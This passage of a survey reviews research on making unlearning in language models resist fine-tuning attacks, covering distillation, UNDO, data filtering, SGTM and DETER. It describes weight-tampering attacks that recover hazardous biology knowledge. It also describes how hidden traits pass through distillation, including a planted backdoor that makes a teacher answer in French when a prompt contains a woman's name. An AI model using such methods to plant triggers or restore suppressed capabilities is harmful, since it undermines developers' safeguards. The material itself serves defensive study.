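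The defences performed better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues designed a short attack in which only a small part of the training data was harmful, then tuned two defences specifically against it. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, though only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, these tuned models all scored 0.82 or more for harmfulness.

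That pattern suits a company that sells fine-tuning on a closed model and can screen its customers' data. It is of little use to the developer of an open-weight model, for whom filtering the pretraining data is the stronger option. Attackers can also use methods other than fine-tuning, and in May 2026 Kuo and colleagues showed that defences built against fine-tuning can fail when they do.

TamperBench didn't test how long unlearned knowledge stays hidden. Most of the evidence on this still comes from the people who built the defences, and their figures for the same method differ widely.

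## Distillation, data filtering and suppression during pretraining

Most defences against later fine-tuning start with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge and try to stop attackers from recovering it. A developer can instead try to produce weights that never held the knowledge, either by training a new network on the outputs of an unlearned model or by controlling what a model learns during pretraining. Both methods take far more work than ordinary unlearning, but an experiment on small models suggests why that work may be necessary.

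### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning would last if the resulting model behaved exactly like the retrained reference. They used models small enough that they could train that reference.

The language experiment tested forgetting Korean. The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the retrained reference model was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model was trained on all four operations alongside English text, and the reference model's training data had more English in place of multiplication and division.

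Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to copy the reference's outputs on both the retain set and the forget set. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_z \pi_R(z\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_R(z\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_R(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference gives to next word $z$ after text $x$. It is zero only when the two models give every possible next word the same probability, and in training it fell almost to zero. They trained a second network in the same way, but from random starting weights.

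Finally, they fine-tuned both copies and the reference on the forget set for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and keeping the attacker's best result at each step. They measured prediction loss on unseen Korean text and accuracy on unseen multiplication and division problems. The copy made from the original model relearned quickly, while the copy that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference.

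The attack was strong enough to teach the abilities from scratch. In the Alignment Forum discussion *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers notes that it used up to 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic, and that even the reference model reached 50% on the arithmetic problems. Recovery alone would therefore not have shown that an ability had survived unlearning, so the evidence is the difference in how quickly the models recovered.

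Both copies had learned from the same outputs, so the faster one's head start must have come from its original weights. A tester who compared only outputs would have judged both copies successfully unlearned. This is a problem for any test that compares an unlearned model's answers with those of a retrained reference, such as the statistical test on TOFU. The experiment covers only broad skills in very small models, and Korean made up half of the original model's training text, so a handful of facts might leave less behind in the weights.

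### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

In practice there is no retrained reference to serve as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead, a method they call unlearn-and-distil. They made the teacher unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, using gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words on forget-set text. They then trained a student of the same size from random weights on the teacher's outputs. The students relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

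The quality of the teacher limits how good the student can be. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the operations it was meant to retain and 6.8% on those it was meant to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher unlearned with maximum entropy. Distillation helped both models, but it helped the RMU model less.

The main practical advantage is that less data has to be labelled. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation text needed none. Filtering the original data would have meant classifying all of it.

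Removing the forget set from the distillation text is not a substitute for unlearning the teacher. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post by one of the researchers, describes a preliminary experiment in which they left that data out and the student still did well on the forget set. The remaining text was probably similar enough that the student could learn the skill from the teacher's predictions on it.

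### UNDO and its price

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and uses distillation to repair it. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind that developers use to initialize a new network. With $\alpha=0$ the student is the unlearned model itself, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is an entirely new network.

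Most of the comparisons use $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$. A weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 then becomes $0.4\times0.50+0.06\times0.30=0.218$. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. In the tests, too, $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

They measured robustness on a scale between the unlearned model and a model trained on filtered data:

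$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

$P$ is performance on the forget set after relearning. If an attack brought the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, robustness would be 50%. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the amount of computation. For arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. *Distillation robustifies unlearning* reports that about 30% of the computation needed for retraining gave 50% robustness. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as the filtered model with 60 to 80% of that computation.

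That saving may be smaller in computation, because the comparison counts only training steps. In distillation, the teacher also has to process every text, which adds roughly a third to the computation of an ordinary step if the teacher is as large as the student. On that estimate, 60 to 80% of the steps would take 80 to 107% of the computation. The teacher's extra computation doesn't affect the saving in labels.

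UNDO held up better than SAM and RepNoise on Korean and arithmetic, especially after 500 steps of relearning. The results on WMDP were less clear. For those tests, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, so they multiplied every weight by 0.75 before distillation. Across seven kinds of relearning attack, UNDO made both RMU and maximum entropy more resilient on biology and cybersecurity. But it also lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

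Lee and colleagues blame too little training, since the text they used for distillation was only 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining corpus. This is plausible, but they have not yet tested it with a longer run. For now, the evidence that UNDO beats methods that need less compute comes from the small models.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later and more pessimistic piece by one of the researchers, argues that robustly unlearning material from a finished model may be impossible, or at least impractical, and that the methods that work either keep the model from ever learning the material or damage the model enough. This conclusion goes beyond the experiments, which tested only a few unlearning methods. CIR combined with the removal of dominant components has since limited relearning to a few points on WMDP, although that result comes from the combination's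 developers.

### Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

The case for distillation assumes that a student learns only what its teacher's outputs reveal. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, casts doubt on this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

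The usual explanation applies to a student that starts near its teacher in weight space. Suppose the student's weights are $\theta_0$ and the teacher's are $\theta_0+d$, where $d$ is small. On any text, their outputs differ by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top Jd$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Then

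$$d\cdot(\eta J^\top Jd)=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step can't lead away from the teacher's weights, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait.

This matters for UNDO because its student is a damaged copy of the teacher. The teacher suppresses knowledge that its weights still hold, so repairing the student by distillation might restore some of that knowledge. But the argument covers only a single training step and a small difference between teacher and student, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same alignment over a longer run. Lee and colleagues' relearning tests would detect any knowledge that returned this way, but they can't distinguish it from knowledge that survived the damage.

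A student with random weights should be safer, but perhaps not completely safe. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as pretraining text does. In experiments on models without chat training, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

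Distillation can pass on abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill that no other model would have. After distillation on unrelated text, the student could do the task fairly well, though worse than its teacher. They also gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. Several of the effects were stronger when the student learned from the teacher's full word probabilities, as it does in unlearn-and-distil.

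Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. This is reassuring for unlearn-and-distil, because a student that starts from random weights needs all of them trained. The effect also depended on context. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same system message as in training, but in only 12.9% without that message, compared with 8.9% before training.

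The teachers in subliminal learning experiments also differ from an unlearned teacher, because they still displayed the trait or had the ability available. An unlearned teacher suppresses the ability, so its outputs on ordinary text may reveal less of it. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, the teacher had never known the forgotten material and so could not pass it on. Better evidence against leakage is that some students of unlearned teachers also relearned the material nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Subliminal learning is therefore a good reason to run a relearning test on every distilled model, but it doesn't refute distillation as an unlearning method.

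### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, tested the more direct approach of keeping hazardous biology out of pretraining. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

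They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the key terms had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training, where it kept about half of the flagged documents. Neither showed a noticeable loss of ability outside biology.

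The researchers also found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far above chance. This flaw affects how to read other WMDP scores. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test that scores each answer without showing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added test. On the multiple-choice questions, circuit breakers suppressed knowledge slightly better than filtering did.

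Filtering's advantage appeared when attackers with access to the weights fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers for 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining. They were also the most resistant in every tampering test except one, which disturbed the activations and scored multiple-choice answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge but quickly undid circuit breakers.

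The researchers caution that 10,000 steps may not be much of a barrier, because an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over \$200,000 to produce. It is unclear how much protection that gives against a well-funded group.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information a user supplies. The filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 questions when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breakers interfered with their use of the abstract, and combining them with filtering also improved resistance to worked examples in the prompt and to disturbed activations. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers note that someone who can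 find the right abstract may gain little from the model.

They also tried teaching the model false biology, rather than only withholding the facts. Mixing invented documents into the last phase of training gave no clear improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. Even false text about biology may have helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

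Filtering seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general behaviour. Other groups that filtered out toxic or harmful text found that, after safety fine-tuning, their models sometimes resisted prompt attacks less well than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. If so, filtering won't do much to prevent deception or other behaviours that need no specialist knowledge.

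### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Data filters make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents only at 44% precision, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would keep more of the useful text but also let more hazardous text through.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the hazardous text but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). The developer reserves a few units in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

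| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the unwanted subject | all | only the reserved ones |
| Clearly on other subjects | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model was trained to process ordinary text without them, so removing them does little harm to its other abilities.

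The method tolerates labelling errors because knowledge of the unwanted subject tends to collect in the reserved weights, where the labelled examples have put it. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the subject mostly changed these weights too, even without masking. In one test, they trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, including 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so less than 1% of what the unlabelled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the network.

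They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In the relearning test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the model predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data. This took 13 million tokens of biology for RMU, 85 million for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million both for SGTM and for a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took roughly two thirds of that amount for SGTM and the broader filter, compared with a tenth for RMU.

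SGTM may resist relearning partly because the model it produced was weaker, as it was slightly worse on general text than the filtered models. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages. The models were also too small to test on WMDP, so the results measure how well they predict text, not whether they could help an attacker.

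Moving knowledge into removable weights after training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method for doing this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. REX adds new experts, trains the hazardous knowledge into them and then removes them. Masking gradients as SGTM does left a WMDP score of 68.4% after the removal, because it kept new learning out of the old experts but didn't erase what they already knew. Additional training to move existing knowledge into the new experts lowered the score to 30.5–36.6%, and a further clean-up removed the remaining hazardous knowledge.

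### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the filtered documents to another use. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and pretrained on what was left. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents they had removed. With $\eta$ as the current learning rate and $\ell_F$ as the prediction loss on those documents, the simplest form of the step is

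$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_F(\theta),$$

with $c$ equal to 5 in most of the experiments and 3 for the largest model. Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to destroy it, but here 50 steps of ordinary training follow each step of ascent and repair much of the damage.

The attacker had the weights and fine-tuned on medical papers from PubMed, using whichever learning rate worked fastest. The table shows how many million tokens it took to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained without any filtering:

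| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER made the attacker do about 20 times as much work as document filtering did, and about 14 times as much as RMU did. It barely changed the loss on general text. It reduced knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone, but less than RMU.

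Every method failed before the attack ended, and the amounts of training data involved were tiny. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model was pretrained on. The amounts are also far below the 85 million tokens that Shilov and colleagues needed to undo a filter on a model similar in size to DETER's second smallest. One likely reason is that the attacker's target was the unfiltered model's PubMed score. That model had learned medicine from web pages, so an attacker who trains on PubMed papers can match its score partly by picking up their style. On medical questions, the DETER model remained worse than the filtered model until the end of the attack, but by then it was no better protected than the model with token filtering.

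DETER takes 20 times as much text to teach as a filtered model, so it must contain something that hinders learning. Its extra resistance doesn't mean that its weights hold less medical knowledge than the filtered model's. Gradient sealing is meant to hinder learning in a similar way, but in a finished model.

Suppression worked poorly when it shared the optimizer's running record of past gradients with ordinary training. Performance on biology dropped severely, and the extra medical loss vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping separate records avoided this. Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining slowed relearning further, but did more damage to the larger model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes.

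### Costs and who can pay them

| Method | When it starts | Extra computation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-distil | after training | up to a full training run | under 0.01% of the data |
| UNDO, strongest setting | after training | 60–80% of the steps for retraining | under 0.01% of the data |
| Filtering | before pretraining | under 1% | a classifier for the whole corpus |
| SGTM | from the start of pretraining | 5–6% | a classifier, which may miss more |
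| DETER | during pretraining | about 2%, and a third to a half more memory | a classifier for the whole corpus |

The figures for filtering, SGTM and DETER cover only what each method adds to a training run the developer would do anyway. For a company planning a new open-weight model, filtering is the obvious first choice, because it adds little compute and has withstood the largest attack tested, on the largest models tested. SGTM and DETER might improve on it, but nobody has shown that they work on models with more than about a billion parameters.

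A company that already has a finished model can use these three methods only by training it again. Unlearn-and-distil makes most sense if the company already plans to distil the model, since unlearning the teacher first adds little to the total cost. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model usually lacks both the original pretraining data and the computers to process that much text, and would have to use a short repair like the one that reduced Gemma-2-2B's general ability.

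The provider of a closed model has more options. SGTM produces two models from one training run, so a provider could give vetted researchers the complete version and everyone else the version without the reserved weights. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted users a filtered model and a database of the missing material. Because the filtered model can still use that material when it appears in the prompt, the provider can control access to the knowledge by restricting the database. With an open-weight release, anyone who has the material can supply it, and copies downloaded before the developer adopted any of these methods still contain the knowledge.
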